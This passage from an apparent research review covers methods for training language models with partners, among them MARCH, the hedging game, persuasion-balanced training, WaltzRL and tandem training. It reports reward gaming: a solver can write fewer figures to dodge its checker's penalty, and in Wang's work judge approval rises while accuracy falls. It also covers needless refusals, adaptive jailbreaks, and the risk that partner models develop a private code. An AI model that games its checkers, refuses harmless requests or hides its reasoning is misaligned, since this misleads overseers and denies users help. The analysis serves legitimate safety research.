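Training the checker as well as the solver did not improve hallucination scores on general questions, and added about four points on biomedical ones. Most of the reduction in false claims therefore came from penalizing the solver, which a developer could do with a fixed checker. Li and colleagues did not test this. Even in their solver-only version, the checker changes during training because it shares the solver's weights.

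Training the checker helped more with ordinary question answering, where it added more than six points in both cases. The checker finds facts in long documents, a skill that multi-step questions also require, so the gain could come from extra reading practice instead of cooperation. Training one model on the same reading exercises, without linking the model's reward to a solver's answer, would show which explanation is right.

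The rise from 19.3% to 37.8% also starts from an unusually weak baseline. Ordinary preference training with a general reward model brought the same Llama model to between 45% and 49% on these questions, and adding MARCH raised its score by about five points.

The form of the reward affected the results more than training the checker did. When both roles were trained on general questions, penalizing an answer in proportion to its share of wrong figures gave an average of 55.5% across the seven tests, compared with 61.3% for an all-or-nothing penalty. On the biomedical data, replacing rewards of −1 and 0 with 0 and 1 lowered the average from 59.1% to 50.4%. Both scales rank answers in the same order, so the 8.7-point gap suggests that the results depend heavily on details of the training procedure.

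### Claiming less and checking only numbers

The solver can avoid an all-or-nothing penalty more often by making fewer errors or by writing fewer figures. Suppose each figure it writes has a 95% chance of matching the checker's. An answer with ten figures then avoids the penalty 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and an answer with three figures avoids it 86% of the time. To reach 86% with ten figures, the solver would have to cut its error rate per figure from 5% to about 1.5%, which is much harder than leaving out seven figures. By the formula, an answer with no figures always earns the full reward.

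Li and colleagues saw a change in this direction. The proposer asked fewer questions as training went on, and the drop was steeper when the checker trained too. Either the solver was writing fewer figures or the proposer was skipping some. Instructing the proposer to ask at least three questions largely stopped the decline. But the proposer could meet this requirement with easy questions, and it doesn't require the solver to write anything useful.

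The higher accuracy on multi-step questions is evidence that the model did not simply stop giving information. For longer texts, the best evidence would be the number of true claims per answer before and after training, but Li and colleagues report only the number of questions. The hallucination tests cannot show whether the model gave less information, because they judge whole answers, and a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain a false claim.

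In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a single model without a learning partner and examined how many correct claims it still made after training. A fixed 32-billion-parameter verifier compared each complete answer with documents from the web and gave it 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. With Qwen3-8B, this training cut the hallucination rate in long answers by 39% in relative terms, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. On short questions, the model said "I don't know" more often and gave 44% fewer wrong answers on one test and 22% fewer on another.

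So an all-or-nothing reward can reduce false claims without joint training or hiding the answer from the verifier. The comparison with MARCH is loose because the tasks differ and the verifier here is four times the size of the model it checks. MARCH may be more useful to a developer who has no stronger model to act as verifier.

Checking only numbers leaves a large part of an answer unexamined. In one of MARCH's published examples, the solver uses seven headings to describe a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe. The proposer writes five questions, all about percentages, that cover only three of the headings. It writes no question about the statement that links the disease to eating soursop fruit, for example.

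A claim can mislead even when its figures match. In the same example, the solver writes that 52–59% of patients have hallucinations. The checker finds both numbers and passes them, but 52% comes from one group of patients and 59% from another. The solver has combined two separate results into a single range.

Scores rose on all the benchmarks, which cover many kinds of claims, so some of what the model learned from numbers seems to have carried over to other kinds. Li and colleagues don't separate numerical errors from other errors, so their results don't show whether a model trained this way also makes fewer errors about causes, names and conditions.

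### When hiding information helps

MARCH includes no test with a checker that can see the solver's answer, so the effect of hiding the answer is unknown. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison directly for an older method that involves no training. A model drafts a text, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft. The model answered the questions with the draft in view in one version and without it in another. The table gives results for biographies, with approximate counts of true and false facts calculated from the averages.

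| Version | Share of facts supported | Facts per biography | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Answers written with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Answers written without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft removed a little under one false fact per biography, but also about one true fact for every three biographies. A separate step that compared the new answers with the draft helped more, removing further false facts and restoring some true ones. Hiding the draft also helped on a harder task, listing the members of a Wikipedia category, where 22% of entries were correct with the draft hidden, compared with 15% with it visible.

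Dhuliawala and colleagues got better results from open questions, such as where someone was born, than from yes-or-no questions that stated the claim. In their examples, the model tended to agree with a stated claim whether or not it was true. MARCH's questions are open because the checker must supply the number itself.

Hiding other kinds of information has a weaker effect. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then had the model that wrote the pieces look for the errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. The model scored 28.6% in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced the work, and 27.1% in the original session. This difference could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored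 21.7%.

A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), gave the same work to other models, with and without the original requirements. Withholding the requirements raised the scores of two weaker reviewers by 2 to 3 points and left the strongest reviewer's score unchanged, but Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. In both experiments, the reviewer read the text it was judging. MARCH hides the claim from the checker, which removes the most direct way for the checker to copy a mistake.

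A fresh review does not remove errors that the solver and checker each make independently because they are the same model. Song found 56.7% of the planted errors by combining one fresh review from the original model with one from a different model, and 42.7% with two fresh reviews from the original. Part of that gain may come from the other model being more capable, since two reviews by that model alone found almost as many.

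A model that checks its own answers may also reject correct ones. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not clearly improve. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, whereas a reviewer from another model family made 2.3 and raised accuracy. An all-or-nothing reward magnifies the effect of such false alarms. If MARCH's checker misreads 5% of figures at random, it will penalize 40% of correct ten-figure answers.

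### Learning to hedge and to search

Training can make a model more dependable by removing false claims or by teaching it to signal which of its claims are doubtful. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which agents do better as a group if they are honest about what they know. One agent, the asker, receives a factual question and passes it to two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search PubMed, a database of medical research. Each helper can search or rely on memory, and it labels its reply as an answer or a hedge, meaning a guess. The asker sees both replies and gives the final answer.

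All three agents are copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and share their weights. The group's reward is the overlap between its final answer and the known correct one, minus a small penalty for each search. Nobody tells a helper when to hedge, and its label affects the reward only because the asker uses it to choose between conflicting replies. Even before training, when one helper was confident and the other hedged, the asker passed on the confident reply 80% of the time.

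A simplified version of the game shows why honesty earns more reward. Suppose a question is about a small town. The Wikipedia helper will be right 80% of the time if it searches, the PubMed helper 30%, and either one 20% if it guesses. Searching lowers a helper's reward by 0.05. If only one helper searches, the asker believes it; otherwise, the asker picks one at random. Each entry gives the expected reward for the Wikipedia helper, then for the PubMed helper.

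| | PubMed helper searches and answers | PubMed helper guesses and hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia helper searches and answers | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Wikipedia helper guesses and hedges | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.20 |

The Wikipedia helper scores higher by searching, whatever the PubMed helper does. If the Wikipedia helper searches, the PubMed helper scores 0.80 by hedging and only 0.50 by searching, because a second confident reply would compete with the better one. The only stable outcome is therefore that the Wikipedia helper, which is better informed, sounds confident and the PubMed helper hedges.

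This depends on the helpers having different strengths. If both tools worked equally well on the question, either helper could search while the other hedged, and both outcomes would be stable. It would then be impossible to tell from the labels which helper was better suited to answer.

For training, Eisenstein and colleagues ran the game 32 times per question and grouped the runs by their sequence of actions, such as "ask, search, answer, hedge". They picked the sequence with the highest average reward, then trained the model on the best run that followed it. Averaging first reduces the chance of rewarding a lucky guess. They repeated the process three times.

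### Does the skill survive without a partner?

Eisenstein and colleagues then tested the model alone, with one search tool. They also trained a single model without the game. For each question, they used the known correct answer to decide whether the model should have answered, searched or hedged, and trained it to do that. The table shows each version's score with the Wikipedia tool, from 0 to 1, and how often it searched (in brackets). Training did not include the last two sets of questions.

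| Questions | Untrained | Trained in the game | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.423 (97.2%) | 0.538 (18.2%) | 0.542 (13.6%) |
| PopQA (less famous people and things) | 0.338 (99.5%) | 0.321 (48.0%) | 0.293 (18.8%) |
| Natural Questions (mostly familiar topics) | 0.407 (97.8%) | 0.404 (20.5%) | 0.395 (9.2%) |
| EntityQuestions (mostly obscure topics) | 0.521 (99.4%) | 0.434 (36.2%) | 0.373 (13.1%) |

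The untrained model searched almost every time, even when Wikipedia was a poor source for the question. After the game, it searched less than half as often on every set, and its biomedical score rose by more than eleven points because irrelevant search results no longer misled it. But on EntityQuestions, where a search usually helps, it searched too little and its score fell by almost nine points, though direct training did even worse.

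The game also improved the model's hedging when it worked alone on familiar kinds of questions, with little sign that the improvement extended to other kinds. Eisenstein and colleagues ranked questions by how strongly the model preferred "answer" to "hedge", and checked whether its answers from memory were better near the top of the ranking. On the two familiar sets of questions, the ranking was much better than the untrained model's and slightly worse than the directly trained model's. On the two new sets, all three rankings were close in quality.

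The directly trained model shows that a developer who has the correct answers and knows which skill to teach can train a model to hedge without a partner. The game's advantage is that models learn when to hedge without instruction. A single model trained on the game's reward alone would have no incentive to hedge, because the reward depends only on the content of its final answer. Cooperation creates that incentive. Eisenstein and colleagues did not train a single model this way to check, but another experiment supports the explanation.

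In this version, the asker could see which helper had sent each reply, so it could learn to trust Wikipedia on towns and PubMed on proteins, regardless of the labels. The final answers were about as accurate, but the model's hedging became much less informative, and on the new questions it was clearly worse than the untrained model's. Hiding the helpers' identities was therefore essential, but for a different reason than in MARCH. It made the asker rely on the helpers' own statements of confidence, so those statements had to be informative.

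The game did not teach the model to abstain in the strict sense, because a hedged answer still includes a guess. An application could withhold hedged answers, but the game does not show how harmful a wrong answer would be to a user compared with no answer.

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained one model at a time to abstain. For each training example, the model answered a trivia question and then, without seeing that answer, a related question written by a stronger model. It then answered the original question again, this time with the related question and its answer in view. The example ended with an answer if the model's two answers to the original question agreed, and with an abstention if they didn't. The researchers kept only examples where agreement came with a right answer and disagreement with a wrong one, and excluded false statements from the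 text the model was trained to produce.

With Gemma 2 9B, the model from the hedging game, training reduced wrong answers from 22.0% of trivia questions to 9.7%, and right answers from 77.0% to 74.3%. Abstaining when several sampled answers disagreed did nearly as well, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% right. Training had a clearer advantage with Llama-3.2-3B, whose right answers fell from 63.5% to 62.3% after training but to 32.1% when it abstained on disagreement. The two studies use different questions and measures, so comparing them can't establish whether a game or individual training is better at teaching models to express doubt.

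### Teaching a model when to change its mind

An uncertain model must also either keep or change its answer when someone contradicts it. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B answer trivia questions, then replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, although the reply contained no new evidence.

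The proposed remedy, persuasion-balanced training, uses conversations between two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model first answers a trivia question separately, because otherwise the second tends to adopt the first one's answer. They then discuss the question for up to four turns in total. At each turn, the speaker writes several alternative replies under different instructions, such as to argue logically, appeal to emotion, hold firm or give way. These replies form a tree of possible conversations, in which a branch ends when the two models agree.

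Each reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus the points of all the replies that follow from it. Suppose one model has correctly named a singer and the other has proposed someone else. If the first model replies "I disagree" without repeating the name, that reply might score 0 itself but lead to two right answers, for a total of 2. If it accepts the wrong name instead, that reply might lead to no right answers. The training pairs these two replies and teaches the model to prefer the one with the higher score.

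Adding up the points may favour resistance, because accepting a correct answer ends the conversation with one point, while continuing to argue can earn several if the later replies are right. The researchers found more examples of justified resistance than of justified acceptance, and they discarded some of the resistance examples to balance the two.

They also trained versions on only one kind of example. The last two columns of the table come from conversations in which the other speaker offered the opposite of what the model had said.

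| Llama 3.1 70B | Right before "Are you sure?" | Right afterwards | Kept a right answer against a wrong one | Adopted a right answer in place of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.1% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to accept | 65.2% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Trained only to resist | 43.9% | 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced training | 73.2% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The model trained only to resist was stable but useless, because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer at all. Balanced training almost eliminated the losses from an empty challenge and also made the model slightly more willing to accept good corrections. Putting the last two columns into the formula for the conformity threshold would move the threshold from about 57% to 78%. This estimate is rough, because an agent in a normal discussion doesn't always hear the opposite of its own view.

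Smaller models benefited less. Llama 3.1 8B lost 2 points of accuracy instead of 27 when challenged, but its accuracy before the challenge fell from 61.6% to 54.7%. In a separate test, a speaker argued at length for false statements. Balanced training cut the rate at which the 70B model adopted them from 60.8% to 22.7%, but Mistral's rate barely changed (44.0% to 41.8%). On the part of that test about common misconceptions, Mistral's rate rose from 31.1% to 55.2%.

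Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had the 70B model discuss trivia questions with the weaker 8B model. With two untrained models, the result depended on which one answered first, because that model was also the first to receive a conflicting answer and often accepted it. The team was 8.7 points less accurate when the stronger model went first. Balanced training of the stronger model only raised the team's average accuracy over both orders from 71.7% to 74.2% and made the order matter much less. But when the trained model went first, its final accuracy was still 2.1 points lower than when it answered alone.

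Both the trained and the untrained teams improved through discussion on yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning and were not part of the training. The untrained team reached 78.5% when the weaker model started and 73.2% when the stronger one did. The team with a trained stronger model reached 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively.

This is individual rather than joint training, because one model trained on other models' conversations. It never trained with its eventual partner, and the partner stayed unchanged, yet the team became more reliable. The versions trained on only one kind of example show that the balance between kinds matters. They don't show that the conversations were necessary, because nobody trained a model on the correct answers to the same questions without the conversations.

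The training also did little to make the models express doubt honestly. An analysis of Llama 3.1 8B found that whether it switched answers depended almost entirely on the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. This helps when the model's knowledge is sound, but it also leads the model to keep a wrong answer that it rates as probable. In a sample of 20 discussions with the 70B model, both speakers often said they were 100% confident, and in 11 of the discussions the trained model tried to persuade its partner partly by repeating itself.

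## Joint training for safe answers and understandable work

A model that makes few false claims can still help someone do harm, refuse an innocent request, or solve a problem in a way that nobody else can check or continue. Two methods from October 2025, WaltzRL and tandem training, address these failures, which MARCH and the hedging game did not. Both base a model's reward on what a partner does with its output. Both partners learn in WaltzRL, but only the stronger one learns in tandem training, so tandem training is not strictly joint training.

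### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

Developers train chat models to decline dangerous requests, but people can disguise a request so that the model answers anyway. Making the model more cautious reduces these unsafe answers, but it also makes the model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to steal someone's heart. A model that refused everything would never give an unsafe answer, so a safety score means little without the rate of needless refusals.

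One common defence is a safeguard, a separate classifier that replaces any answer it rates as unsafe with a refusal. It may block a long, useful answer because of one risky paragraph, and it cannot turn a needless refusal into an answer. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, instead trained a second model to suggest improvements, a method they call WaltzRL.

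### How WaltzRL rewards feedback

Both models start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The conversation model answers the user. The feedback model reads the answer and can flag it as unsafe or as a needless refusal. If it raises neither flag, the user receives the answer unchanged. Otherwise, the feedback model writes advice, and the conversation model revises its answer once.

In one published example, a user asks about legitimate ways to disguise the source of income, and the conversation model refuses. The feedback model flags the refusal and suggests discussing blind trusts and offshore accounts in general terms, and the revised answer does so.

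The rewards come from WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful answers and refusals. The conversation model earns 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model earns

0.65 × D × L + 0.25 × L + 0.10 × F

D is the reward for the revised answer minus the reward for the first one, or 0 if there was no revision. L is 1 if both flags match WildGuard's verdict, and F is 1 if the output has the right format.

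Training has two stages of 10,000 prompts each, half of them disguised harmful requests and half harmless but sensitive ones. Stage 1 trains only the feedback model, while stage 2 trains both models and drops the middle term of the formula.

| What happens | First answer | Revised answer | Flags | Feedback reward, stage 1 | Feedback reward, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback turns a bad answer into a good one | 0 | 1 | Right | 1.00 | 0.75 |
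| Feedback fails to improve a bad answer | 0 | 0 | Right | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Feedback spoils a good answer | 1 | 0 | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The feedback model leaves a good answer alone | 1 | None | Right | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues intended the reward to penalise harmful feedback, but their formula cancels the penalty. Feedback can only do harm by spoiling a good answer, and a good answer gets feedback only if the flags are wrong. In that case L is 0, which removes D from the sum. If L were removed from the first term and the middle term were dropped, feedback that spoiled a good answer would receive a reward of −0.55.

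In stage 1, the feedback model earns 0.25 for a correct flag, which still gives it an incentive to leave good answers alone. In stage 2, it earns 0.10 whether it leaves a good answer alone or spoils it. The researchers dropped the bonus in stage 2 because most answers were good by then, and they worried that the flags would adapt too closely to such one-sided data. They kept L in the first term because the flags became less accurate without it.

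The missing penalty may have led to more revision requests. On OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests that models often refuse, the feedback model flagged answers for revision 29.9% of the time after stage 1 and 43.1% after stage 2, even though training had improved the first answers in the meantime.

Rewarding improvement made answers safer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced D with the reward for the revised answer alone, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.7% to 8.4%, while needless refusals fell slightly, from 7.6% to 6.7%. The simpler reward also gives the feedback model credit for answers that were already good before its feedback.

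### What joint training added

WildJailbreak, the main safety test, consists of disguised harmful requests. The averages in the table cover three tests of unsafe answers and two of needless refusals.

| System | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, average | Refused, OR-Bench | Refused, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safeguard | 16.0% | 9.0% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
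| Untrained pair | 19.4% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.7% |
| Original model given the true labels | 10.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 16.6% |
| Model trained alone | 13.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| Model trained alone, with a safeguard | 7.3% | 5.3% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Pair in which only the feedback model learned | 8.1% | 5.1% | 22.4% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

WaltzRL had the lowest averages for both failures, while the safeguard reduced unsafe answers but increased refusals. But a model trained alone on the conversation model's reward achieved about three quarters of WaltzRL's improvement on WildJailbreak and nearly all of it on OR-Bench. The remaining two-point difference on OR-Bench, which has roughly a thousand prompts, could be due to chance.

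The 8.6-point difference on WildJailbreak is too large for that, but part of it may come from the chance to revise, since the model trained alone answered only once. A control like the one Zeng and colleagues used would pair that model with a separately trained feedback model. Zhang and colleagues did not test this pairing, so the benefit of learning together remains uncertain.

Training both models worked better than training only the feedback model (last two rows). Training the feedback model alone cut unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from the untrained pair's 19.4% to 8.1%, but it raised refusals on OR-Bench from 18.3% to 22.4%. The large drop in refusals therefore depended on training the conversation model.

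In the baseline with true labels, Zhang and colleagues converted the correct verdict on each first answer into a fixed sentence that told the model to avoid unsafe content or to avoid refusing. The model still refused 28.2% of the OR-Bench requests, while the untrained pair refused only 18.3%, even though its flags were wrong on more than a third of the requests. Explaining why a request is harmless, or outlining an acceptable answer, seems to work better than just telling the model to answer.

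General ability hardly changed, although the training included no ordinary questions. The conversation model's score went from 68.0% to 68.1% on MMLU and from 34.8% to 33.8% on a set of graduate science questions. It scored 37.0% both before and after training on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, so safety training did not appear to affect its truthfulness.

The feedback model also learned to intervene less often in ordinary conversations. On a set of everyday instructions, it triggered revisions 6.7% of the time, down from 42.6% for the untrained pair. The untrained pair's revisions made answers worse, lowering their win rate against a reference model from 37.2% to 32.2%. After training, revisions lowered the win rate only from 35.9% to 35.3%.

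### The pair as the unit of reliability

The 4.6% rate of unsafe answers was measured with the two models working together. The conversation model also improved on its own, as its first answers earned more reward over the course of training, but the revised answers still earned noticeably more at the end. The main results do not include a safety score for the conversation model without its partner. Anyone who deploys it alone should therefore expect a rate of unsafe answers above 4.6%.

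The feedback model also learned to advise only one conversation model. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research to build a feedback model that could work with any partner. Until someone does, a developer who updates the conversation model may have to train the pair again. Running both models also takes more computation, because the feedback model has to read every answer, including those it approves.

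Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker now has to get past two models. This protects users most if the models fail on different requests, but both started from the same weights and may share weaknesses. The tests also used only attacks that were fixed in advance. A real attacker could observe the pair's replies and adapt, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks are usually stronger.

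### When the same judge trains and tests

WildGuard supplied the reward during training and also labeled test answers as unsafe or as refusals. If it consistently misses some kind of harmful answer, training will not discourage such answers and may even encourage them, and the test will not reveal the problem.

Suppose WildGuard misses one in ten unsafe answers and makes no other mistakes. The original model's measured rate of 39.0% would then mean a true rate of 43.3%. If training removed only answers that WildGuard can detect, the 4.3 points it misses would remain, and the true rate after training would be 8.9% rather than 4.6%. That would still be a large improvement, but the trained model would give almost twice as many unsafe answers as reported.

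People who have checked WildGuard's verdicts on other models' responses mostly agree with them. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), an annotator who could not see the verdicts agreed with 525 of 540 verdicts (97.2%). In *Mood Matters* (2026), agreement was 91.7% on 120 responses. *MUSE* (2026) found only 72.9% agreement on 140 responses from longer conversations, but the WaltzRL tests use single requests. None of these checks covers answers from WaltzRL, where training against WildGuard could have made WildGuard's mistakes more common.

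*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows that training can raise a judge's approval of a model's answers while their accuracy falls. Wang trained small models on school mathematics, with rewards from a judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. In one case, the judge's approval of answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the strongest judge and a larger model, approval rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy stayed at 61%. The larger model's accuracy rose by about five points when the reward was based on the correct answers.

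Spotting a refusal is easier than spotting a mistake in a calculation, so WildGuard may be harder to mislead than Wang's judges. But judges can also flag harmless responses as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labelers reviewed 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and considered 5,205 of them harmless. The audit did not include WildGuard, but the four other judges it tested often did little better than chance on such responses. WildGuard might therefore have overstated the original model's failures as well as understated WaltzRL's.

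WaltzRL and the model trained alone both trained on WildGuard's verdicts, so comparing them is more trustworthy than comparing WaltzRL with the original model. A blind human review of answers from all three would be a better test.

Even a perfect judge of harm and refusal would miss some bad answers. In another published example, a user asks about the advantages of playing down environmental conservation, and the conversation model refuses. The feedback model supplies a neutral sentence about differing perspectives, and the revised answer expands on it without naming any advantages. The revised answer is neither harmful nor a refusal, so it meets the conditions for full reward.

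A safe answer can also depend on superficial cues, such as a single alarming word. *A²Safe* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar improvement reward with training on pairs of nearly identical questions about images, where one small change makes a harmless question dangerous or a dangerous one harmless. A model that reacts only to surface cues will get one question in such a pair wrong.

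### Tandem training

A person or another model sometimes has to check a model's work or take it over. To train for this, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, have a strong model, the senior, write each solution together with a weaker one, the junior. A coin toss decides which of them writes each word. The senior learns from the solutions that reach the right answer, and the junior's weights never change.

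Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the senior gets each step right 99% of the time. Alone, it solves 90% of problems (0.99¹⁰), however obscure its writing. If the junior writes five of the steps, and gets each one right 95% of the time when it can follow the senior, the pair solves 74% of problems (0.99⁵ × 0.95⁵). If unfamiliar notation lowers the junior's rate to 70%, the pair solves only 16%. Unlike ordinary training, tandem training therefore gives the senior a strong incentive to write clearly, and nobody has to define clarity in advance.

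West and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The senior was a version of Llama-2-7B trained on these problems, and it solved 39% of them. It had also learned from its training data to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. The junior, an ordinary chat version of the model, solved 24% and did not use this notation.

Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's answers contained the brackets. After 20 updates, none did, and the senior solved 33% of the problems alone. Its accuracy later settled at around 30%. As a control, West and colleagues trained the senior on its own solutions with the same algorithm. The brackets stayed in 99% of answers, so the partner caused the senior to drop them in tandem training. Accuracy fell in the control too, from 40% to 34%, which suggests that the simple training algorithm caused much of the loss.

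That algorithm discarded wrong solutions, which probably biased the training towards easy problems. In a later version, the senior also learned from failures, and the junior's words counted for only a fifth as much as the senior's. Accuracy stayed at about 40%, and the notation still disappeared.

In the main experiments, the senior trained on the junior's words as fully as on its own, so it could have dropped the brackets by imitating the junior's style. The later version gives the junior's words less weight, which also makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

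The senior also adapted to its partner's language. When the junior wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, an English-speaking senior switched completely to that language within 50 to 80 updates. This could inconvenience a user who wanted English. The choice of training partner therefore determines who will find the senior's work easier to follow.

### Keeping accuracy when a partner takes over

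Llama-2-7B is an old model, and GSM8K solutions are short. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the junior. They updated the senior only on its own words, so it was not trained directly on the junior's text. In the test, the two models took turns writing one reasoning step each. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts.

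| Training | Senior alone | Senior and junior taking turns | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty for moving away from the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.8% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The tandem-trained senior was about as accurate alone as the ordinary one and lost almost no accuracy when the junior wrote every other step. The penalty also made the senior more compatible with the junior, but mostly by limiting the senior's ability. A high value in the last column is therefore useful only alongside a good solo score.

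Joint training improves modestly on ordinary training. It leads by 2.3 points in the table and by 1.4 points on single attempts over three of the four test sets. Problem-by-problem comparisons suggest that the lead is real. Joint training took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8 because two models had to run at every step.

Jiao and colleagues warn that success after a handoff does not prove that the junior understood the senior's reasoning. The junior might solve part of the problem independently, or the senior might repair its mistakes on the next turn. The senior also trained with the same junior that took over in the test. Trained partners can depend on each other's habits, as the role swap in *Stronger-MAS* showed, so a test with an unfamiliar model or a person would be more informative. Jiao and colleagues propose training with a varied group of juniors.

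### What accuracy misses

When a model's work is hard to follow, a reviewer is less likely to notice mistakes and whoever takes over may have to start again, but an accuracy score doesn't measure either problem.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how easy the reasoning of twelve open models is to follow. They gave weaker models increasingly long opening portions of a stronger model's correct reasoning and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The more accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, however, came first for usefulness and was among the four most accurate.

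Useful reasoning was also easier to check, at least in mathematics. A small model tried to identify the wrong solutions from each larger model. On naturally occurring errors, its F1 score was 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. On graduate science questions, the relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length, probably because the small model lacked the facts needed to check the answers. The study compares existing models, so it does not establish that training a model to be easier to follow would make its errors easier to find.

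Clear reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In one of Wang's examples, a model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Every step was easy to follow, and the strongest judge in the main experiments accepted the answer. West and colleagues caution that their training could make reasoning more persuasive in the wrong setting. If both partners learned, they might also develop a private code that people can't understand, so the researchers recommend outside checks and requiring the partners to use ordinary human language.

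## Groups of agents observed in lifelike work

Published joint-training experiments mostly use small models and problems with short, checkable answers. Developers also run groups of far more capable agents for hours or days on open-ended work, and several have reported what happened. Some of the failures they describe appear only with many agents, a long run or a shared environment. The developers say much less about whether the agents had practised cooperating during training or had only instructions and a place to exchange messages.

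### Searching for software flaws

The most favourable result comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt. The agents coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents searched assigned parts of the code. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview; the last three rows are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

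| | Independent agents | Coordinating group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 310,000 | about 100,000 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core code | about 310,000 | about 200,000 |
| Share of flaws that the other method also found | 57% | 5% |

The group appears to be three times as efficient, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Anthropic judges that within those directories the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. The rough figures in the table still show the group ahead, but one side found only 21 flaws, so the difference could be due to chance. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search anywhere, which a developer could also give to independent agents.

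The group of agents found 266 flaws. The independent agents found 21, and the group also found 12 of those, so running the independent agents as well added only nine. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they found only 12 of the same flaws, but those 12 were more than half of what the independent agents found.

Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search in future. Anthropic does not say whether it trained these models, or those in its other tests, to work with partners.

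### When agents depend on one another's work

An agent that misses a security flaw doesn't hinder the other agents' searches, but agents working on the same code can get in one another's way. Anthropic also tested this kind of work by having groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game in a shared repository. The games were all bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. The models differed mainly in how they coordinated.

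Anthropic measured how many proposed changes ended up in the shared code and how much the agents worked on the same files. For the second measure, it took the share of each file that other agents had written and weighted it by the agent's own share. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, close to the 0 it would score if it worked alone.

In groups of 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few of these reached the shared code. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their proposals accepted, but only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that shared files heavily and still completed most of its proposals. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference.

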